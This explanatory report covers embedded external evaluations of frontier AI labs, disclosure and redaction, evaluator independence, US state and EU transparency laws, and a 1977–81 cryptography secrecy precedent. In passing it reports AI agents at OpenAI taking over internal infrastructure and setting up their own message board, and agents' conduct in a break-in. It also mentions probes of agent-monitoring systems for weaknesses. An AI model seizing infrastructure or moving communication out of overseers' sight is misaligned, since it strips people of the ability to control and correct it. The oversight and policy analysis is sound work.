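*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators could work inside a lab. They would usually work in its offices, with about the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who assess similar risks. If the lab refused them something, it would have to give a reason.

| Access to | Examples | What it can reveal | Drawback |
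|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Monitoring tools, test environments, unreleased models | Whether a safeguard works in practice | It exposes valuable methods, and tests can disrupt real work |
| Staff | Interviews, questionnaires, meetings, internal chat | Habits and doubts that nobody has written down | Staff may censor themselves, or reveal unrelated secrets |
| Documents | Incident logs, test results, board minutes | Whether the evidence supports the lab's claims | A court may later demand whatever the lab has shared |

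Evaluators need all three so they can check each against the others. For example, a written procedure may require staff to review every alert, while the logs show that staff review few of them.

The paper, published in September by the research institute GovAI, lists five benefits. Evaluators can examine risks that depend on how a lab uses its own models, and they can follow up surprises by asking the lab's staff in person. They may find weaknesses before they cause an accident. If an accident happens, they can start investigating sooner, because they know the systems and have already signed the contracts. The fifth benefit is security. A lab that gives a remote evaluator deep access has to send credentials or data over the internet, whereas on its own premises it can lend the evaluator a laptop and control what leaves the building.

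Charnock and colleagues also list three drawbacks. Evaluators may learn trade secrets, sometimes by overhearing them. They may find something embarrassing or legally awkward. The work also takes time, perhaps more of the evaluators' than the labs', since few organisations are qualified to do it.

A court could order a lab to hand over an evaluator's report. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a lab can avoid this risk by refusing to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues still think the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks. That is plausible for the public, but less clear for a lab with something to hide.

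### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators had carried out two embedded assessments by the time the paper appeared. In one, METR looked for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In the other, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
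| When | March 2026 | July and August 2026 |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days |
| Staff | One person | A small team |
| Main limits | Covered only some of the monitoring systems, with a follow-up only tentatively planned | The team could not query the model involved or get direct access to infrastructure data |

METR reported on 26 March that its employee had discovered several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic. At least one would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of the company's systems, which is good evidence that inside access adds something. One person found several in three weeks, which suggests there were more to find. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious ones, but METR's report doesn't describe a procedure for what would have happened if it hadn't.

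The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they came back twice because early drafts of their report had gaps, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Such an investigation therefore depends on the evaluators' own computing tools and staff as well as on what the lab lets them see.

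### From silence to a detailed report

An embedded evaluator always reports to the lab. What the public gets is a separate decision, for which Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the assessment took place |
| A statement | Who assessed which lab, when and for what purpose |
| A summary | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations |
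| A detailed report | All of that, plus the methods, the supporting evidence and the open questions |

A bare statement that evaluators worked at a lab can mislead, because people may assume the lab passed. A summary tells them what the evaluators concluded but gives them little basis for disagreeing. A detailed report lets them look for mistakes, but it takes longer to prepare and gives the lab more to object to.

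Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The lab could correct factual errors and redact sensitive material, but could not remove a finding for being unfavorable. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The lab would then publish which recommendations it planned to follow.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a lab block publication after it has seen the findings. These might persuade a nervous lab to take part, but the lab could then commission several assessments and publish only the flattering ones, much as Meta could with its scores on Chatbot Arena. If the evaluator could still announce each assessment's purpose and dates, readers could at least count the missing reports. The researchers want labs to guarantee that they can't block findings at all.

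### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The pilots mainly concerned safeguards and incidents. METR's next project at Anthropic, which it reported on 5 November, produced the kind of capability finding that outsiders most lack. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research and development.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees, roughly nine times the effort of the March pilot. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also saw employee survey results.

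Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most employees. These dates let evaluators place models that the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but gave METR more than METR had expected.

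Because METR had no identical company working without AI to compare Anthropic with, it measured whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, so that it could then judge how much of the change was due to AI. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Current pace (earlier pace = 1) |
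|---|---|
| Main calculation from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Calculation including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At a pace of 1.9, Anthropic would have made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The figure of 1.4 is the main reason for doubt. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide to its progress.

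The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a right answer. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding which experiment to run, could be faster or slower. Brinsa writes that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought the pace had probably doubled.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025.

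That guess makes it possible to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, as distinct from how much the pace has risen overall. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the pace has risen to 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it has tripled. These figures are somewhat too low if AI was already helping before October 2025.

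### Comparing the public and private versions

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this estimate because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

METR could read the private version of the same risk report, which was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It thought that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

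Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate. But a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, and neither could an evaluator without the private report.

The difference affected how METR judged the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

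### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

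METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The right to disclose redactions solves one problem with voluntary disclosure. In Dye's model, a firm with bad news can stay silent because outsiders don't know whether it has any news. Here readers know that Anthropic has more evidence, roughly what some of it concerns, and that independent people have seen it. They don't know which conclusion each piece supports. METR's conclusions give some indication, since it reached them after seeing the full evidence. But METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it, so another competent reader might have reached a different conclusion.

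Different parts of the assessment are checkable to different degrees.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Look for the same trend in the public scores of released models |
| The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included | Attempt a similar calculation with Epoch AI's public index |
| Extra training compute isn't the cause | Compare it with outside estimates of Anthropic's compute, which are rough |
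| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Judge whether METR's reasoning is plausible |

The headline estimate is thus the easiest to test, though only for models that Anthropic has released. The claim about what caused the acceleration is the hardest to test, and it matters most to anyone worried that AI will soon improve itself with little human help. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation of the evidence without publishing any of it, and Anthropic has said it wants several organisations to monitor its pace.

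People have nonetheless drawn strong conclusions from the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the assessment led many to expect very advanced AI sooner, though he regretted the redactions. AP (2026) summarized it as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the limit to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3, which METR was free to publish. Redactions are therefore not the only reason the public may be more certain than the evaluators.

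### Why evidence matters as well as conclusions

In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. The public would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but wouldn't have to trust that they had judged every hard scientific question correctly.

Cotra gives three reasons. First, labs learn about each other's safety practices mostly from public information, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Second, outside scientists can contribute only if they have something to examine, and they have less to gain than lab employees from going faster. Third, people can judge the evaluators only if they see more than a verdict, because from a verdict alone, a careless or overly friendly evaluator looks the same as a good one.

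The last reason applies especially when labs choose their own evaluators. A lab that wanted an easy assessment could hire a lenient firm, and the public might not find out for years.

Cotra considered the Hugging Face investigation a fairly good example. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but she thought a careful reader of the report could interpret it about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment were in a much weaker position. The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with contractual rights. Figures on what makes a lab's research faster could be very useful to competitors, whereas an account of how agents misbehaved in one incident gives them little help. A change in contractual rights can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI could also have redacted any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

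### Promises of editorial independence

In September, the labs' chief executives had promised evaluators considerable freedom. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an external team with ongoing access, including desks, laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. As Charnock and colleagues summarize the limits he proposed, a lab could remove details that would endanger security, legally privileged material, commercially sensitive facts and other parties' secrets. It could not remove a finding just because it looked bad. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access.

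*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates and the companies' replies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in September | Evaluators may publish key findings "without editorial control" | Evaluators have "editorial independence" |
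| Reported position until at least 5 October | Strict control over publication | Strict control over publication |
| Reply to Reuters | Evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reviews and approves reports from new ones | It doesn't want to approve whole reports, usually removes secret details, and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts |

Two unnamed people gave the account of the talks, and one of them said that Anthropic's negotiations with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. The companies' replies are better evidence, because both companies acknowledge keeping some control.

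Anthropic's reply is also hard to reconcile with some of its contracts. A week later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, which was not a new evaluator, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. In practice METR decided what to publish, but only because Anthropic used neither right. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, and kept all its conclusions.

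Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. METR's assessment, published two weeks later, disclosed a right to redact but no veto. Yet Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which relied solely on the company's internal risk report, and a great deal from the November assessment, which drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data. Evaluators with more access collect more that a lab wants to keep secret, so their reports can have more gaps.

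As Brinsa puts it, METR controlled its methods and conclusions under the November arrangement, while Anthropic controlled the evidence. This arguably keeps Amodei's promise, since METR published its key findings. But the right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader than the four categories he had proposed. Even those categories would let a lab redact a lot, because almost anything about the speed of its research is commercially sensitive. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

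Contracts can be less strict than this. According to Stan, one contract that Reuters saw says that labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent.

### The fear of leaks

According to Reuters, the labs worry most that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

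The worry that an evaluator could leak confidential information is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information either time, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. It already sorted information into six levels of confidentiality. METR (2026) explained in February that at the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename.

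Both METR incidents involved METR's own systems, which gives labs a reason to prefer evaluators who work on the lab's laptops. To limit the risk that evaluators pass on secrets from memory, Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. If the rule is strict enough, evaluators could pose less risk than the lab's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

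The proposed restrictions would also make evaluations worse. Employees may speak less freely if a colleague is watching the interview. And if evaluators can't work at two labs at once, the few qualified people will find it harder to compare labs, which is one of the most useful things they can do. METR had earlier assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one report, and the four companies let it publish without their approval.

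### Who pays the evaluators?

METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it accepted free tokens for Anthropic's models, which Bot Mutiny says it used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that it relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of frontier labs. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It acknowledges that it uses a significant number of free tokens from the companies it studies.

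These rules remove the most obvious pressure, and METR has criticized Anthropic. When it reviewed the company's February report on automated research, METR found that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing survey answer as negative. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic gave METR more access after this criticism.

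METR still depends on access to unreleased models. Donations could pay for the tokens it now gets free, but they can't buy that access. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose the part of its work that nobody can do from outside, and its staff have probably thought about that.

Anthropic's other arrangements are commercial. In September it appointed Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. Stan describes Faculty as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, although METR had already completed the March pilot. Anthropic is paying Faculty. According to the headline of an earlier story in The Next Web that Stan links to, Anthropic admitted in the announcement that this was not how the arrangement should work.

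Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices by that date.

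Accenture is so large that one fee is unlikely to make it dependent on Anthropic, but the team doing the work may still be reluctant to lose a prestigious client. Faculty is also new to this role, so its reports seem to fall under Anthropic's policy of approving what new evaluators publish. A firm would find it hard to convince sceptics, however good its work, if the lab both paid it and approved its reports.

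The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has set out minimum conditions for embedded assessments. As Charnock and colleagues report them, evaluators should:

- have full editorial control
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest
- avoid significant commercial ties with the labs they assess
- refuse any payment or reward that depends on the result

A fixed fee could meet these conditions if it were not part of a larger business relationship. Whether Faculty meets the condition on commercial ties therefore depends partly on how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic. Faculty's readiness to let Anthropic approve its reports would be a more serious problem, because it would conflict with full editorial control.

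### Auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Older industries have had the same problem for a long time, and in several of them the inspected firm pays.

| | Who chooses the inspectors | Where the money comes from | How the rules limit close ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of listed US companies | The company, through its board | The company | Senior auditors must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client |
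| Large US banks | A government regulator | Fees that banks pay the regulator | Certain senior examiners can't accept pay from a bank they examined for a year |
| US nuclear plants | A government regulator | Mostly fees that operators pay the regulator | Inspectors rotate |
| Embedded AI assessments | The lab | Donors or the lab | Whatever the contract says |

Banks and nuclear plants pay fees that support the agencies inspecting them, but the inspectors can still be strict because the firms can't dismiss them. The American bank regulator keeps staff permanently at institutions with assets above $500 billion, and every nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. Unless a law requires an audit, an AI lab can choose not to invite an evaluator back, even one funded by donations. If a law does require an audit, the lab may still be able to choose a different evaluator.

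Company audits are the closest parallel to Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, since the client chooses and pays the auditor. Before accepting a client and every year afterwards, American audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence. Such rules reduce the risk to independence but don't remove it. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit itself. The Enron case is a good argument for the Forum's condition on commercial ties, which a lab and its evaluator could satisfy now by publishing all the contracts between them.

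International nuclear inspection offers a possible compromise on who chooses the evaluators. The International Atomic Energy Agency selects its inspectors, but a state must consent to each one, partly so that it can protect industrial secrets. The state's representatives may accompany the inspectors, much as labs have proposed that their employees watch evaluators. In a similar system for AI, an independent body would assign evaluators, and a lab could object to a particular person, such as someone about to join a competitor. If a lab rejected one person after another, the body could say so publicly.

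Rotation would be harder to copy. It prevents inspectors from growing too friendly with the people they inspect, but each new team has to learn a lab's systems from the beginning, and few organisations could supply a replacement team. Where rotation is impossible, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who have never worked inside the lab should periodically review the embedded team's findings. These reviewers would need to see the unredacted evidence, so the lab would have to trust a few more people with its secrets.

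## What must labs publish by law, and can governments stop publication?

Contracts between labs and evaluators determine most of what the public learns from inside a lab, but three American states and the European Union have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish some safety information. These laws mainly cover released models, and developers give officials most of the required information about unreleased models in confidence. The US government has little legal power to stop a private lab from publishing its own results, but it has considerable informal influence.

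### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and the final amendments followed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Those amendments replaced much of the act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and a second set of duties follows later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

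All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, such a developer must publish:

- a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and what it does if they could
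- a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played

A system card can serve as the transparency report, so the law required little new from labs that already published one. It mainly prevents them from stopping. A summary also gives mostly headline results rather than the evidence behind them, and none of the three states requires a lab to publish its transcripts, prompts or scoring rules.

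Developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts about a frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore release an extremely capable model without publishing any test results.

The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available for others to use, and giving outside testers access doesn't count. If a lab keeps a model for its own staff, it must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The states keep these summaries out of public records. California officials were therefore entitled to a summary of any such assessment of Anthropic's Model 2, but the public learned about the model because Anthropic chose to describe it.

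New York's law is slightly stricter than California's. A California lab can set a different reasonable schedule for its summaries by telling the state, but under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the regulator must agree to the change. New York's regulator may also consider further publication requirements, so the duties could grow without a new law.

In all three states, a lab may redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, as they did from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. But neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the lab to check whether a redaction was necessary.

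The fines are small compared with a large lab's spending. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is $50 billion, or $1 million every ten or eleven minutes. Bad publicity probably deters large labs more than the fines do.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban covers voluntary statements by labs. It should discourage exaggerated claims of safety, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to cut candid passages that the law doesn't require.

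### Findings that the state laws leave out

The states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

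This definition excludes many of the most important capability findings of 2026. A model that helps a human hacker find software flaws falls outside it if the human supervises the attack. Weaknesses in cryptography also fall outside it unless a model exploits them on its own. The laws don't require labs to report how fast their models are improving either, so OpenAI did not have to publish its loss curve and Anthropic did not have to let METR estimate its pace. A lab might need to mention that its research had sped up if it believed this made losing control of a model more likely, but that would depend largely on its own judgement.

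The rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, an August 2026 newsletter, reports that OpenAI had found AI agents taking over some of its internal infrastructure several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had set up a message board to talk to each other. OpenAI revealed this at a security conference. Under SB 53, an incident that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this incident qualified. If it did, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state in confidence, and the public would get only anonymized, combined figures, starting in 2027.

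Officials can also learn about dangers from employees. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of such incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. These protections don't extend to telling a journalist, and they may not cover most capability researchers.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check on large AI developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of them to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as listed companies do with their financial auditors. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that does a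 lot of other work for a developer could audit it.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the lab has published under the act, so it could notice if the lab had used "trade secrets" to hide an embarrassing result. The lab may insist that the auditor read the material on its premises and take no notes. The lab must publish the auditor's report, with "appropriate redactions", within 30 days of receiving it.

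The act guarantees even state officials only the redacted report. But another clause exempts unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

The auditor must report whether the lab followed the law and assess its internal controls, but need not repeat any capability test. A lab could therefore pass with a framework full of weak tests, as long as it ran them. The audit would be better at catching lapses like Anthropic's, which left contractors' conversations without bioweapon filters for eleven months, if the lab's framework had promised those filters.

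Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). That share hardly matters for publication, because anyone can read a report that a lab posts on its website to comply with one state's law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. The Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

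Developers send most of the information to the Commission's AI Office. The Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data, but not their test results. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act's other requirements. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, including its capabilities and test results. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

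The Code could make brief public findings more informative. In a passage that METR quotes, it requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a company published its tiers, it could report a capability briefly by naming the tier, as OpenAI can with its "High" level, though each company would still define its own tiers.

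The Act is ambiguous about unreleased models. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, with some conditions, but also states that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. This can happen well before release, so officials may know that a model exists long before the public does.

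| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Public test results | Summary for each released model | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Summary where necessary, under the Code |
| Internal models | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries | Unclear |
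| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European fine is large enough to worry a frontier lab. It could reach $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

### Proposals in Congress

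No federal law yet requires comparable disclosure. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

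*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Its July version would have required transparency and incident reports from any developer above 10²⁶ operations. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also listed cyber threats alongside chemical, biological and nuclear ones, which might have closed part of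 the gap in the state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have changed.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent organisations for testing. A lab would have to show its results to someone outside the company, even if the public never saw them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models both before internal use and before release. It would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow. To enforce this limit, CAISI would need regular measurements of that growth, which existing laws don't cover. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three proposals but point out that most of its measures would start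 only after 18 months. By then, at the current pace, the models it was written for would be long out of date.

The White House gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois's requirement begins. These auditors do not have to publish anything unless the terms require it.

### The government's unpublished rules

Under an executive order from June 2026, the administration drew up a framework for testing frontier models before release. It finished the framework around the end of July and showed it to only a few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

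According to leaked details reported by Transformer, the framework covered models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defined neither term clearly. It encouraged companies to wait until a model was nearly ready for release before sharing it with the government. Once they shared it, their own staff could no longer use it. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that this could push labs to use earlier, less safe versions internally. Someone outside government could easily see that flaw once they knew the rule, which is a good argument for publishing it.

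Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is sceptical of regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify its test questions but saw no good reason to hide how the programme worked. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who is on the other side of the debate, made much the same complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation filed freedom-of-information requests, and a group of Democratic senators demanded access. The joint letter from left and right in September, quoted by Semafor, warned of "a loss of public trust".

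Chilson seems right to distinguish the test questions from the rules for testing. A lab that knew the questions could train its model on them, and an attacker might learn from them which abilities worried the government most. Neither danger applies to the rules on which models the government tests, when it tests them, and what happens if one fails.

### How a government can restrict publication

American law gives the government several ways to keep technical information secret, but each fits a private lab's capability findings poorly.

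| Means | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | A lab's independent research usually falls outside it |
| Secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | A lab can avoid it by not applying |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology shared with foreigners | They generally exempt published information |
| Court injunction | In principle, any publication | The First Amendment sets a very high bar |
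| Contracts and security clearances | Firms and people who accept them | They need consent |

Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about them no matter who produces it. No comparable law covers AI capabilities. In 1979 a judge used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar material.

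People who receive classified information usually have to let the government review what they later write about related subjects. If the NSA required security clearances for cryptography research at AI labs, as it was reportedly considering, it could control publications that it can now only ask labs to withhold.

A government may be able to stop publication just by asking. Labs want government contracts, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize an approval process that the administration already runs. A lab that needs a favorable decision on its next model has a strong reason to agree if the government asks it to withhold a finding. The lab may also want to withhold the finding if publishing it would help a competitor. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the lab had agreed reluctantly.

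### The cryptography dispute of 1977–1981

The closest precedent began in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineers' association IEEE to warn that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting could break the rules on arms exports. Meyer said he was writing as a private citizen. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, presented his students' papers himself, because a professor could withstand a court case better than a student could.

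In 1978 the government also tried compulsion, imposing secrecy orders on two patent applications. One came from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other from a group that had designed a voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders within months after public protests. That May, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms export rules to stop scientists from publishing cryptography would be unconstitutional.

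The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. The American Council on Education convened a group of academics and an NSA lawyer. In February 1981, the group recommended voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. A committee with members from outside the NSA would advise on disagreements, but authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would damage research.

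Many researchers cooperated, and the NSA objected to few papers. Academic cryptography grew rapidly during the 1980s, so the review evidently did not seriously damage the field, though nobody can count the projects researchers avoided because of it. The review probably worked as well as it did because it placed little burden on authors and they could refuse.

Governments have sometimes failed to keep cryptography results secret. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Secrecy inside government didn't prevent rediscovery either. Clifford Cocks, at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, devised essentially the RSA method in 1973. Three researchers at MIT found it independently and published it in 1977.

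The same arrangement would be easier to run with AI labs, and could miss fewer findings, because it would cover a handful of companies instead of a scattered academic field. But the professors of 1981 did not need the NSA's approval for anything else, and they could complain publicly if it treated them badly. A lab's researchers usually need their employer's permission to publish, and the employer may need the government's goodwill. If the company and the government both prefer silence, outsiders may never learn that there was a paper to review.

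## How should a lab decide what to publish, when and to whom?

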